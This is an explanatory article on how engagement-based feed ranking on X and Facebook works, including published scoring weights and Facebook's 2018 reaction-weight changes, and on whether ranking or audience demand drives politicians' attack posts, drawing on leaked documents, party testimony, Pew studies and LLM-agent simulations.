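# Engagement-based ranking and divisive posting by politicians

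## How a feed ranks posts and what a politician sees after posting

Engagement-based ranking orders a social media feed mainly by how much engagement the platform's software expects each post to get from the person reading. Engagement is anything users do with a post that the platform can count, such as liking, replying, sharing, clicking or spending time viewing it. The main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X (Twitter until 2023) work largely this way. The older chronological feed, which several platforms keep as an option, shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Platforms have a commercial reason to prefer ranking because it keeps more users coming back than a chronological feed does, according to the review of earlier work in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

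Politicians post to the same feeds as everyone else, and the platforms show how many likes, replies and shares each post gets. Critics argue that this pushes politicians toward attack posts, which criticise or insult political opponents. Others answer that politicians would attack one another anyway, because their audiences, parties and voters reward it. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and Twitter/X, and some of it may not apply to other countries or platforms.

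### From a published post to a reader's feed

No platform can score every post for every reader, so the process starts with a search for candidates. X's default feed, called For You, combines posts from accounts the reader follows with posts by strangers that a machine-learning model retrieves, according to the description that X (2026) publishes with its code. For each candidate, a model then estimates how likely this particular reader is to like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The software multiplies each of these probabilities by a weight, a number that the company sets for that action, and adds up the results:

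score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action)

Filters remove posts that break the rules or that the reader has already seen, and the rest appear roughly in order of score.

Suppose a politician publishes two posts, a progress report on a local road scheme and an attack on the other party. The model predicts how likely one reader is to like, reply to or share each post, with the probabilities shown below. The company weights a like at 1, a reply at 15 and a share at 5. All the numbers in this example are invented.

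| Post | Like | Reply | Share | Score with reply weight 15 | Score with reply weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress report | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.10 | 0.072 |
| Attack post | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

The progress report scores 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.10. The attack post scores 0.06 + 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.42, of which 0.30 comes from replies. If the company cuts the reply weight to 1, the attack post's score drops from about four times the progress report's to about twice, even though the posts and the reader are the same. The attack post still scores higher because its predicted likes and shares are also higher.

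The score only determines where a post ranks among the other candidates in one person's feed, so a post with four times the score does not necessarily get four times as many readers. If the other candidates are weak, both posts appear near the top and the difference in score hardly matters. If enough of them score around 0.2, the reader sees the attack post but stops scrolling before reaching the post about the road scheme.

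A predicted reply raises a post's score whether the reader is likely to reply in agreement or in anger. Researchers separate stated preferences, which are what users say they want to see, from revealed preferences, which are what their behaviour suggests they want. Ziv Epstein and colleagues compared the two among 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, using a questionnaire on personal values and a browser extension that recorded their feeds. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reported that the clear mismatch was in replies, which made up only 6.8% of interactions but often went to posts that conflicted with the user's stated values. Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, argued in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that platforms misread this angry engagement as a wish for more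 of the same. The "not interested" button is one of the few ways a stated preference enters the formula directly.

### What X has published

Facebook has used a similar formula, with its own weights for reactions and comments, but X's is the best documented because the company has put much of its ranking code on GitHub, a site for sharing software. It first released code at the end of March 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. According to DW's *Twitter reveals code showing why tweets pop-up*, Musk promised to release "literally everything that contributes to showing a tweet" within weeks.

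The main repository from that release, named the-algorithm, sets out the stages described above. About half of the candidates came from accounts the reader followed, by X's own account. A simple "light ranker" helped to sort them, and a neural network called the "heavy ranker" did the main scoring. But the company withheld the training data and the model weights, as Social Media Today reported, and Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, called the release highly redacted. (Model weights are the internal numbers a neural network acquires in training, which turn a reader's history into a prediction. They are separate from the scoring weights in the formula.)

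The scoring weights did become public, but an early list caused some confusion. That list, which *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* reproduces, gave likes a boost of 30, retweets 20 and replies only 1, but those figures belonged to a different component from the main ranker. Published readings of the main ranker put a like at 0.5, a retweet at 1 and a reply at 13.5, so the weight on a reply was 27 times that on a like. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* added that negative feedback carried a high weight and that the formula appeared to ignore the time a reader spent on a post.

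X updated this repository in September 2025, although Social Media Today later wrote that it never had. In January 2026 the company published a second one, x-algorithm, for a rebuilt system. The new system makes its predictions with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which X adapted from the Grok model of Musk's AI company xAI. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun said that this code was also "redacted" and that nobody could really use it for an audit. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Wiedemann considered it less transparent in one respect, because earlier versions had contained readable references to Musk's own posts and to Republican and Democratic ones, whereas in the new version the transformer selects the posts.

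The release of 13 August 2026 went much further. It made the public code roughly 10 to 15 times larger and included the filters and the scoring weights, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Social Media Today listed the main weights, which a Business Insider reporter had drawn from the code:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
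| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | −59 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the same code, explains that each weight multiplies the probability that one particular reader will take the action. Social Media Today mistakenly described the weights as points per action. A popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes is also wrong, because the weight does not apply to reports already filed. Rare actions need large weights because otherwise their tiny probabilities would never affect the total.

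The negative weights can greatly lower an attack post's score. With X's weights for likes, replies and reposts, the invented progress report above scores 0.039 and the attack post 0.142. If the model also predicts a one in 2,000 chance that the reader will report the attack post, its score falls by 0.117 to 0.025, below that of the progress report. The same post may therefore rank high for a supporter or an opponent who likes to argue, but low for an opponent who tends to report posts. The real formula sums about sixty such predictions, so this example is only a rough guide to how it behaves.

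*A Like Is Worth 0.5* also describes several adjustments made after the sum. The software multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the reader does not follow its author. An author's second post in the same batch keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%, which works against a politician who posts all day. Another step thins out posts that closely resemble one another. Of a few thousand candidates, 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the reader. Separate visibility rules can block a post altogether, and are stricter for readers who do not follow the author. One of these rules, written for Brazilian electoral law, removes certain posts from recommendations during the country's 2026 elections.

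X can also change the weights quickly. *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that in July 2026 X began to favour posts from mutual followers, people who follow each other. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, later said in a post quoted by 404 Media that X made the change because the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts that provoke anger, and that the company had known this. He said that the new boost was 15 times and had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but gave no measurements. The boost in the August code is smaller. It adds 15 to the ordinary reply weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large. Few politicians follow most of their followers back, so the change presumably helps their posts less than those of a reader's friends.

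X may next increase the weight it gives to viewing time. In the August code, each predicted second of viewing adds only 0.004 to a post's score, so about two minutes count as much as a like predicted with certainty. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that Musk said in October 2026 that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether users finish reading, with uncertain effects on what users see.

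X has not disclosed important parts of the system. The only itemised list appears in an anonymous guide, *What's missing*, and deserves some caution. The list includes the live model's trained weights, the instructions for the AI system that labels content, some rule files and severity cut-offs, and the advertising auction. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the code on GitHub is the code on X's servers, as several Slashdot readers objected. The trained model is the most important omission here because, although anyone can now multiply X's published weights by a set of probabilities, only X knows what probabilities its model assigns to a senator's attack on the other party. To find out whether the ranking favours such posts, researchers have to measure what appears in people's feeds.

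### What reaches the politician

After posting, a politician sees the numbers of likes, replies and shares that the platform displays publicly under the post. X also shows the number of views. The follower total changes too, but more slowly, and it is hard to trace a rise to any single post. Account holders also have private analytics, which typically report how often a post appeared on screens, how many people clicked through to the profile and how many then followed. In many offices, staff run the account and watch these figures.

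In the August 2026 release, X began to let some users who had posted at least ten times in the past month download a private file from a settings page called "Under the Hood". The file lists any labels on their account or posts that might limit visibility. A politician's office can learn from it that X has restricted its posts. The file does not break a post's score down into predicted likes and replies, so staff who want to know what the ranking favours must still guess from the counts.

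Ranking and visible engagement counts could each encourage politicians to write attack posts. If the ranking shows attack posts to more people, a politician who wants an audience has a reason to write them, even without looking at the likes. This extra exposure is usually called amplification, and it is meaningful only relative to a stated baseline, such as the exposure the same post would have had in a chronological feed. Politicians and their staff also see which posts drew a response and may write more of that kind, regardless of how the feed was ranked.

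A chronological feed removes the reach channel but leaves the feedback channel in place. Hiding the counts would do roughly the reverse. To see how much can remain under a chronological feed, suppose it would show each of the two invented posts to 20,000 people, while a ranked feed would show the attack post to 60,000 and the progress report to 20,000.

| | Progress report, either feed | Attack post, chronological feed | Attack post, ranked feed |
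|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 20,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Likes | 1,000 | 1,200 | 3,600 |
| Replies | 40 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Shares | 80 | 240 | 720 |

Without ranking, the politician still sees ten times as many replies under the attack post. With ranking, the difference grows to thirty times. The two channels are therefore not independent, because extra reach raises the counts that serve as feedback. For simplicity, the example holds response rates constant. A real ranking shows posts to the readers most likely to respond, which should raise the rates, but it also shows them to strangers, who may care less. Even in a chronological feed, shares spread a post beyond the author's followers.

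A staff member could at least partly separate the two effects by dividing likes by views. In the example, the progress report gets likes on 5% of views and the attack post on 6% in either feed, a much smaller difference than between the 1,000 and 3,600 likes shown.

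## The case that ranking and visible counts push politicians to attack

Critics of engagement-based ranking argue that the reach and feedback channels reinforce each other. A politician's office publishes an attack post, which draws more reactions than the office's other posts. The ranking model, trained on how users responded to similar posts, predicts a strong response and places the post near the top of more feeds. The larger audience raises the counts under the post, and staff who see those counts write more attack posts. Rival offices, whose posts now appear lower in the same feeds, must do the same or lose visibility.

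Critics claim that politicians attack more than they would if platforms ranked feeds differently or hid engagement counts, so any evidence for the claim has to involve a comparison. The claim does not require that politics was civil before social media, or that anyone has bad intentions. Frances Haugen, a data scientist who copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research before leaving Facebook in 2021, said in CBS News' *Whistleblower* that nobody at the company was malevolent but that "the incentives are misaligned". Politicians need not enjoy attacking, or think that it wins votes, as long as they want people to see their posts.

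Each step of the loop has its own requirement:

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Attack posts draw more reactions | A politician's attack posts get more likes, replies or shares than the same politician's other posts |
| The ranking spreads them | Attack posts reach more people than they would in a chronological feed |
| The counts look like success | Staff watch the numbers and count angry replies as a good result, or at least as attention |
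| Staff repeat what worked | After an attack post does well, the account attacks more often than it otherwise would have |
| Rivals follow | One office's gain in visibility costs others theirs, and they respond by attacking too |

The loop can run without ranking, since staff could still learn to attack from the counts alone. If staff ignored the counts, ranking would change which posts people read but not what any politician writes, and only a change in what politicians write is a supply effect. The mix of posts could still shift through selection, without anyone changing style, if politicians who already attack gained followers and prominence while milder colleagues lost them. Researchers would have to compare politicians with one another to detect this, because no single account's posts would show it.

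Competition makes it hard for any one party to stop attacking. A feed has few places near the top, and a party that attacks less loses its place to one that keeps attacking. All the parties might prefer a calmer debate, but the first to tone down its posts would lose readers.

### Facebook's reaction weights and the 2018 change

The main evidence for this view comes from Facebook, which changed its ranking formula and whose staff recorded what followed in documents that leaked. In February 2016 Facebook added five reactions to the like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. The next year it announced that all five would count equally in the ranking and "a little more than Likes", as Search Engine Journal's *Facebook Reactions Now More Important Than Likes* reported. According to internal documents, each reaction in fact counted five times as much as a like.

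In late 2017, as the company prepared a larger overhaul of the feed, an employee asked on an internal message board whether the fivefold weight would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones. In the employee's example, quoted in an article carried by the Brazilian news site Canal Meio, a post about buying a coffee might get a few likes from friends, while one headed "Steve Bannon Punches Hillary" would draw angry reactions and perhaps five times the distribution. Colleagues replied that this was possible, and that the company was working hard not to promote posts that bait people into engaging.

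In January 2018, Facebook announced an overhaul called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (Mosseri, 2018) described the aim as getting people to connect more with each other and consume less media alone. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site. The company also had a commercial motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on the leaked documents, reported that comments, likes and reshares had all declined through 2017 and that managers feared users would eventually leave. In tests in August 2018, the new ranking slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day.

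Facebook scored interactions with a point system. CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* gives these values from one of the documents:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Any of the emoji reactions | 5 |
| Reshare | 5 |
| Comment, group message or reply to a public event | 15 |
| Comment, message or reshare with a photo, video or link | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz describe the top category slightly differently, as "significant" comments, messages and reshares. They add that Facebook applied multipliers depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

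In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook executive that the most divisive material was going viral and that his staff felt pressure to make more of it. He cited a BuzzFeed post about things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of that year, so Peretti had his own reasons to object. But Facebook's data scientists took up his complaint in a memo, writing that the ranking had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. They put much of the blame on the weight given to reshares, which unusually often contained misinformation or toxic material. Another internal study, cited in one of Haugen's complaints to the US Securities and Exchange Commission,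 found that the more negative comments a piece of content provoked, the more traffic its link was likely to get, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*.

Facebook was slow to act on these warnings. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. In the spring of 2020 the company stopped boosting civic and health posts for being likely to spread through a chain of reshares. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on such fixes, wrote after briefing Zuckerberg that he would not extend the change to other subjects if it materially reduced MSI.

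Facebook lowered the weight of the angry reaction in stages, but published accounts disagree about them. According to Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You*, Facebook cut anger alone to four times a like in 2018, then demoted posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions in 2019. Canal Meio reports that the reactions had equal weights until 2020, but the same article quotes a researcher who in December 2019 put anger's weight at four. CBS News cites a January 2020 memo that lowered it from five to 1.5. CBS News and Canal Meio agree that it went to zero in September 2020. According to Nieman Lab's 2021 summary of the company's findings, users then saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before. That result supports the claim that the weights affect what people see, but it doesn't show whether politicians changed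 what they wrote.

Facebook set out to reward strong reactions in general, and a wedding photo benefited as much as an insult. Much of the coverage, however, gave the impression that Facebook had singled out anger for promotion. Techdirt rightly objected that love, haha, wow and sad also counted five times as much as a like, which readers of a headline such as the Washington Post's "Five points for anger, one for a 'like'" would easily miss. A Cato Institute commentary pointed out that people used "love" some 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so love did far more to promote posts.

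The correction does not remove the incentive, as a hypothetical example with CBS News' point values shows. The example uses actual responses for simplicity, whereas the real ranking used predicted ones.

| | Likes | Angry reactions | Comments | Reshares | Points | Points with anger at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress report | 300 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 475 | 475 |
| Attack post | 200 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 1,800 | 1,300 |

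The attack post would still have earned 1,800 points if the hundred angry readers had clicked "love" instead. This is Techdirt's argument. But half of those points come from comments, which Facebook, like X, counted regardless of tone. Even if anger reactions earned no points, the attack post would have nearly three times as many points as the progress report. The figure for "love" also covers all of Facebook, including posts about birthdays and babies. Facebook's researchers found in July 2020 that the most common reaction on civic posts was "haha". The more "haha" reactions a post had, the less likely its viewers were to consider it trustworthy, important or good for their community. Even allowing for Techdirt's objection, then, the formula rewarded strong responses of any kind. It would push politicians toward attacks only if attacks were the easiest way for them to get such responses.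 *Negative Sentiment and Congressional Cue-Taking on Social Media* (Macdonald, Russell and Hua, 2022) found that negative posts by US congressional candidates on Facebook did draw more engagement.

### What European parties told Facebook

The most direct testimony that the formula changed politicians' behaviour comes from an internal Facebook report of April 2019, "Political Party Response to '18 Algorithm Change", written after the company's researchers had visited parties in the European Union. Parties told the researchers that the 2018 change had "forced them to skew negative" on Facebook and had led them into more extreme policy positions. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, list the report among the leaked documents that the technology site Gizmodo has published.

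The report's only before-and-after figures come from Poland. One unnamed party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and attributed the shift to the algorithm change. Poland's two main parties, the governing Law and Justice and the opposition Civic Platform, both blamed social media for deepening polarization, and parties described a "social civil war" online. According to the researchers, Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Their teams claimed that they tried not to attack, but added that "you use what works". Similar complaints came from Taiwan and India.

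These accounts describe almost every step of the loop, including the competition between parties. According to a Washington Post article carried by Stars and Stripes, mainstream parties in several countries complained of a "structural incentive to engage in attack politics" and connected it with the outsize influence of radical parties on Facebook. Haugen, who was arguing a case, later paraphrased their position as a belief that parties which refused to take such stances "won't win in the marketplace of social media". Anna Sikora, who ran social media for the Polish left-wing party Razem and had not met the Facebook team, described much the same pressure to the Post. She said that Razem's posts reached many people when they quoted a stupid statement by an opponent, while short videos and posting in groups had limited effect. Without "blood", she said, even most of the party's own voters would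 never see a post.

This testimony comes from interested parties. A party that has turned negative has a strong reason to blame an algorithm. The 2018 change was also meant to show users fewer posts from organisations, so parties had lost reach and wanted it back. American Republicans made the opposite complaint about the same overhaul. In June 2018 their leaders met Facebook executives to object to changes that they believed were holding back conservative content. The testimony also reached the public indirectly, after Facebook's researchers chose what to write down and Haugen chose what to copy. A second internal memo, from April 2019, also mentions "political operatives" relying more on negativity because of the ranking, but its author may have been drawing on the same conversations.

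Still, the parties were speaking privately to the company, and the Polish team was admitting something unflattering. Facebook's spokespeople did not deny the complaints when replying to the Journal, the Post and CBS News. They said that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", which had been growing for decades. The parties had made a narrower complaint, about what they themselves now posted. Facebook's reply is a fair answer only to those who blame it for polarization as a whole.

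Dominik Batorski, a founder of the Polish analytics firm Sotrender, checked the parties' claims for the Post using public data from the major parties' official Facebook pages. Negative posts became more likely to be widely shared after 2018, whereas earlier a mix of positive and negative posts had done well. The incentives therefore seem to have changed as the parties described, but posting on the two largest parties' own pages did not change as expected. Civic Platform's posts had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and Law and Justice's main page became more positive after 2018. The party that reported the move to 80% may have been a different one, and Batorski noted that much of the fighting took place on pages with no official link to a party.

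Other evidence from the period is hard to interpret. In Spain, the share of insults and threats on public pages about social and political questions rose by 43% over 15 months, according to the security firm Constella Intelligence. But the count starts with the clashes over Catalan separatism in the fall of 2017, which could explain the rise on their own. In Poland, the head of social media for the far-right Confederation party called the ranking a "hate algorithm" that suited the party's emotional style. Yet the party had noticed little difference a year after Facebook stopped counting angry reactions. Comments and reshares may have kept its posts high in the ranking, as in the invented example, or its young and unusually active supporters may always have mattered more than the formula.

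### Local party pages in the United States

A study of American party pages offers larger numbers and no testimony. Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, tracked the comments, shares and reactions on the pages of county-level parties. Their data ran from January 2016 to August 2021. For years the two sides had drawn similar responses. Then, in the fall of 2018, responses to Republican posts pulled far ahead, across more than a thousand local parties. Kissell (2022), in *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*, an interview with two of the researchers, gives the totals for shares:

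| | January to June 2018 | January to June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of local Republican posts | 150,862 | 1,684,586 |
| Shares of local Democratic posts | 222,297 | 800,659 |
| Republican shares per Democratic share | 0.68 | 2.10 |

Republican posts went from getting about two thirds as many shares as Democratic posts to getting twice as many, although the Democratic pages posted more often in 2019. Total shares rose about elevenfold for Republicans and less than fourfold for Democrats.

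To date the break, the researchers used a changepoint model, which estimates when a series shifted instead of assuming the date. The estimate matched the timing of Facebook's changes in the leaked documents. The researchers also collected the local parties' Twitter posts and found no such jump. A general surge of enthusiasm among Republicans should have appeared on both platforms, unless it was concentrated among people who used only Facebook.

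Reuning and colleagues nevertheless concluded only that it "seems possible" that the ranking caused the shift. They had no access to the algorithm, so they could not tell which change reached which pages or when. The shift also came several months after the January announcement, close to the November 2018 midterm elections. Facebook had changed the ranking for everyone, so no comparable group of pages remained under the old formula.

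Meta, Facebook's parent company, dismissed the explanation as "implausible" in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022). The company said that the 2018 change had reduced public content such as party posts, and that the trends seemed to coincide with a divisive election cycle. Some evidence supports the second point. In July 2018, before the break, the Pew Research Center (2018) had already reported that Facebook users were responding to members of Congress with a growing number of angry reactions. But the election cannot easily explain why Republican posts kept such a large lead through the first half of 2019, after the midterms. Meta's claim about public content is harder to judge, because pages can collect more shares while reaching fewer people, and only the company knows how many people saw each post.

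Even if the ranking did cause the jump, the study mainly shows who gained reach and is only indirect evidence about attack posts. Local Republican pages may have become more hostile in 2018, or Facebook may have begun to reward what they were already posting. The loop also predicts that the Democratic pages, having fallen behind, would turn harsher to catch up, but we can't tell from share counts whether they did.

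## The case that audiences, parties and voters matter more than ranking

Parties attacked one another long before Facebook changed its formula, and most of their reasons would remain if feeds became chronological again. Those who doubt that ranking matters much make three arguments. Committed partisans enjoy conflict and reward it on any open network. Party competition raises hostility in every channel, including those without algorithmic ranking. And politicians answer to voters, many of whom dislike incivility, so the likes on a post have little influence on what a politician's office publishes next.

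Each argument can hold without the others. They are also in some tension, because the more strongly partisans reward attacks, the more attention a politician gives up by posting for moderate voters.

### What committed partisans want

Politicians' online followers are unrepresentative of the electorate. Among Americans who paid attention to politics on Facebook, those with consistently liberal or conservative views were more likely to follow politicians, according to Pew Research Center's *Partisan Conflict and Congressional Outreach* (2017). Americans with such views were also less willing to support compromise in Washington. A senator's attack on the other party would therefore be well received even in a chronological feed. On this account, a ranking model mostly responds to preferences that users already had.

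David Lazer, a Northeastern University professor who worked on experiments that Meta and outside academics ran around the 2020 US election, similarly told Fortune (2023) that the algorithms were "making it easier for people to do what they're inclined to do". Clegg (2023) noted a consistent result in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*. When the researchers showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, those people became more likely to engage with the ones they still saw.

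But people who prefer like-minded posts do not necessarily want insults. Lazer's remark also implies that ranking may still have an effect, since people usually do more of what is easy. Replies on X show that people also engage with posts that go against their values.

### A network of simulated users

Researchers cannot rerun the history of a real platform without its ranking. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, instead built a small artificial network in which a language model played each of 500 users. Each user had a persona, a written description based on a real respondent to the American National Election Studies, a long-running voter survey. The persona included traits such as age, income, religion and party, and the model added an occupation and hobbies.

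Each run lasted 10,000 steps. At each step the program picked a user at random, and the language model, playing that user, decided whether to write about a news headline or repost something from a timeline of ten posts. It could also follow other users. Five of the posts came from accounts the user already followed. The program chose the other five from strangers' posts, favouring those with many reposts.

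Three familiar patterns emerged. Users mostly followed their own side, and about 8 ties in 100 crossed party lines (an average score of −0.84 on an index from −1, where no ties cross, to 1, where all do). The top 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower numbers. Two other language models produced broadly the same patterns.

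Larooij and Törnberg write that all this arose without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization. But their design did include engagement-based ranking, because repost counts helped select half of each timeline. Of the six changes they then tested, only the chronological feed removed this ranking without adding another selection rule.

| Change to the network | Main results |
|---|---|
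| Strangers' posts appear newest first | The most-followed user had 56 followers instead of 203. Party sorting did not fall, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger |
| Widely reposted posts appear less | The most-followed user had 132 followers. Party sorting and the advantage of partisan users did not measurably change |
| Posts from the other party appear more | Little effect |
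| Posts that software rates high on empathy and reasoning appear more | Partisan users lost much of their advantage, and cross-party ties rose from about 8% to 13%. Attention became slightly more concentrated |
| Repost and follower counts are hidden | Little effect on the network's structure, though users reposted and followed more |
| User biographies are hidden | Little effect |

The chronological result gives the demand argument some support. Without engagement-based ranking, partisans still sorted themselves by party and the most partisan users gained influence, although no user became nearly as dominant. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when no algorithm filters the rest. They also argue that reposting causes much of what people blame on ranking, because each repost introduces an author to new potential followers. They deliberately made the changes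 they tested more drastic than a company would accept, so they regard the effects as upper bounds.

But the personas may account for much of the result. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) used the same framework and left the platform alone, but deleted lines from the personas. If a survey respondent had rated a politician or group at 10 or below on a 100-point scale, the persona based on that respondent included the instruction "You hate" for that target. Other lines gave the user's party and 2020 vote. With all these lines in place, almost no ties connected users from different parties. As the researchers removed them, the share of cross-party ties rose toward the 21.5% that an earlier study had found among US state legislators on Twitter, and partisan users lost some of their advantage in reposts. Deleting the same information only from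 the biographies that other users could see made little difference.

Larooij and Törnberg had therefore written part of the demand that seemed to emerge from their network into the personas themselves. This criticism applies less to their comparison of feeds, since the personas stayed the same while the feed changed. But if simulated users refuse to follow almost anyone from the other party, a new feed can do little to change their behaviour, and the simulation may understate what ranking does to real people. The milder personas are not clearly right either, because no version matched all the real-world figures that Michailidis and colleagues checked.

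Other work with simulated users gives further reason for caution. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language models play a cooperation game. Changing only the layout of a persona, from prose to a list or table, moved the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points in one model but by only one point in another. Simulations can also understate conflict. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that simulated users often drift toward consensus when their models have been trained to be agreeable.

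*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), which has a co-author at Meta, reports a more favourable result. When the researchers added news to the feeds of 13,835 simulated users, engagement with news changed in the same direction as in a comparable experiment on people. Moving news to a prominent position had a larger effect than adding more of it. Simulated users can evidently respond to ranking, at least when researchers measure engagement with news rather than who follows whom.

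Even a perfectly realistic version of Larooij and Törnberg's simulated network would not show whether ranking makes politicians post more divisively. They measured whether partisan users gained followers and reposts, not whether posts contained attacks. Their users also represented ordinary voters, not politicians with staff who track engagement and plan posts.

### Hostility outside the feed

Politicians attack each other for reasons unrelated to social media. A party out of power gains by criticising the party in power, and a fight over a bill gives both sides something to be angry about. Pew's 2017 study covered January 2015 to April 2016, when Republicans controlled Congress and Barack Obama was president. The average Republican member directed angry disagreement at Obama in 15% of press releases and at other Democrats in 2%. The average Democratic member directed it at Republicans in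 4%. The attacks came in bursts after events such as the Republican budget proposal and Obama's nomination of Merrick Garland to the Supreme Court.

Audience reactions also changed when power changed hands. Axios' *Democrats are angrier than Republicans on Facebook* (2018) reported that after Donald Trump won the 2016 election, the share of angry reactions on Democratic officials' Facebook posts more than tripled, while the Republican share stayed at around 10%. A ranking formula common to both parties cannot by itself explain why only one party's audience changed. However, these figures measure users' reactions, not what the officials wrote.

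The longer history also supports this view. By 2016 more than half of Republicans and Democrats had a very unfavourable view of the other party, up from around 20% in the early 1990s, before social media feeds existed. Researchers use the term affective polarization for the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own side and toward the other. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* discusses cable television and talk radio as rival explanations, and notes that other countries have not seen a similar rise. Ranking may still have added to the hostility later.

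Pew's study allows a more direct comparison, because it covered what the same members of Congress published in two channels. Coders classified a sample of 7,000 documents by hand, and software trained on their decisions classified the rest. The most relevant category is "indignant disagreement", meaning opposition that conveys annoyance, resentment or anger.

| | Press releases | Facebook posts |
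|---|---|---|
| Documents | 94,521 | 108,235 |
| Angry disagreement with the other party, average member | 10% | 9% |
| Emphasis on bipartisanship, average member | 21% | 6% |

Politicians' Facebook posts were no angrier than their press releases, which no algorithm ranks. If Facebook had been prompting unusual anger from politicians, the posts should have been angrier. Attacks have also risen in politicians' email newsletters, which no platform ranks either.

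The comparison is suggestive, but press releases are a poor substitute for posts without ranking. Offices write them for journalists, who may favour conflict as much as any algorithm does. The same staff may also write both the posts and the releases, so a habit they picked up on Facebook could spread to the releases and leave the two rates equal.

The channels look less alike on bipartisanship. Press releases stressed cooperation about twice as often as they expressed anger, whereas on Facebook anger was more common. Offices may have used releases to report on legislation, which often has sponsors from both parties. But they may also have learned that cooperation does badly on Facebook, where bipartisan posts drew substantially less engagement than posts containing disagreement.

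Pew warned that both coders and software make mistakes, so the one-point difference in anger means little. The study also left out Twitter, and it ended almost two years before Facebook's 2018 overhaul, so it does not show how members responded to the later formula. It is therefore modest evidence that Facebook had not made members' posts angrier than their other messages by early 2016.

### Why a politician might ignore the likes

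Most voters never react to a member of Congress's posts. If the people who do react are unusually partisan, an office that models new posts on its most-liked ones may please its followers but put off the voters it needs. In 2014, 56% of Americans told Pew that they preferred leaders who compromise to leaders who stick to their positions.

Members' behaviour partly fits this argument. Those from safe districts expressed angry disagreement more often, while moderates and members from the most competitive districts were the most likely to stress bipartisanship. They all used the same platform, Facebook, but those in close races had more reason to worry about voters outside their own party.

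The low rate of anger is also evidence of restraint. Critical posts got more likes, comments and shares in Pew's data, yet about nine in ten of the average member's posts contained no angry disagreement. An office that cared only about engagement would presumably have expressed anger more often. However, official pages also serve other purposes, such as telling constituents about local services, and attacks may draw extra reactions partly because they are rare.

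There are limits to how much voters restrain politicians. People can prefer compromise without disliking harsh language, and those who say they want compromise may still reward a combative politician. Politicians in safe districts probably also have more partisan followers. If so, votes and likes would encourage the same behaviour, and researchers would struggle to separate their effects. Pew found that congressional leaders, who speak for their parties and attract much of the attention, were among the most likely to attack. The public may therefore see many attacks even if the average member is restrained.

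### Meta's position

Meta has used parts of this case in its defence. When the first four papers from the 2020 election experiments appeared in July 2023, Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, wrote that there was little evidence that "key features of Meta's platforms alone" cause harmful affective polarization. The word "alone" makes this a cautious claim, since a platform could worsen polarization without being its only cause.

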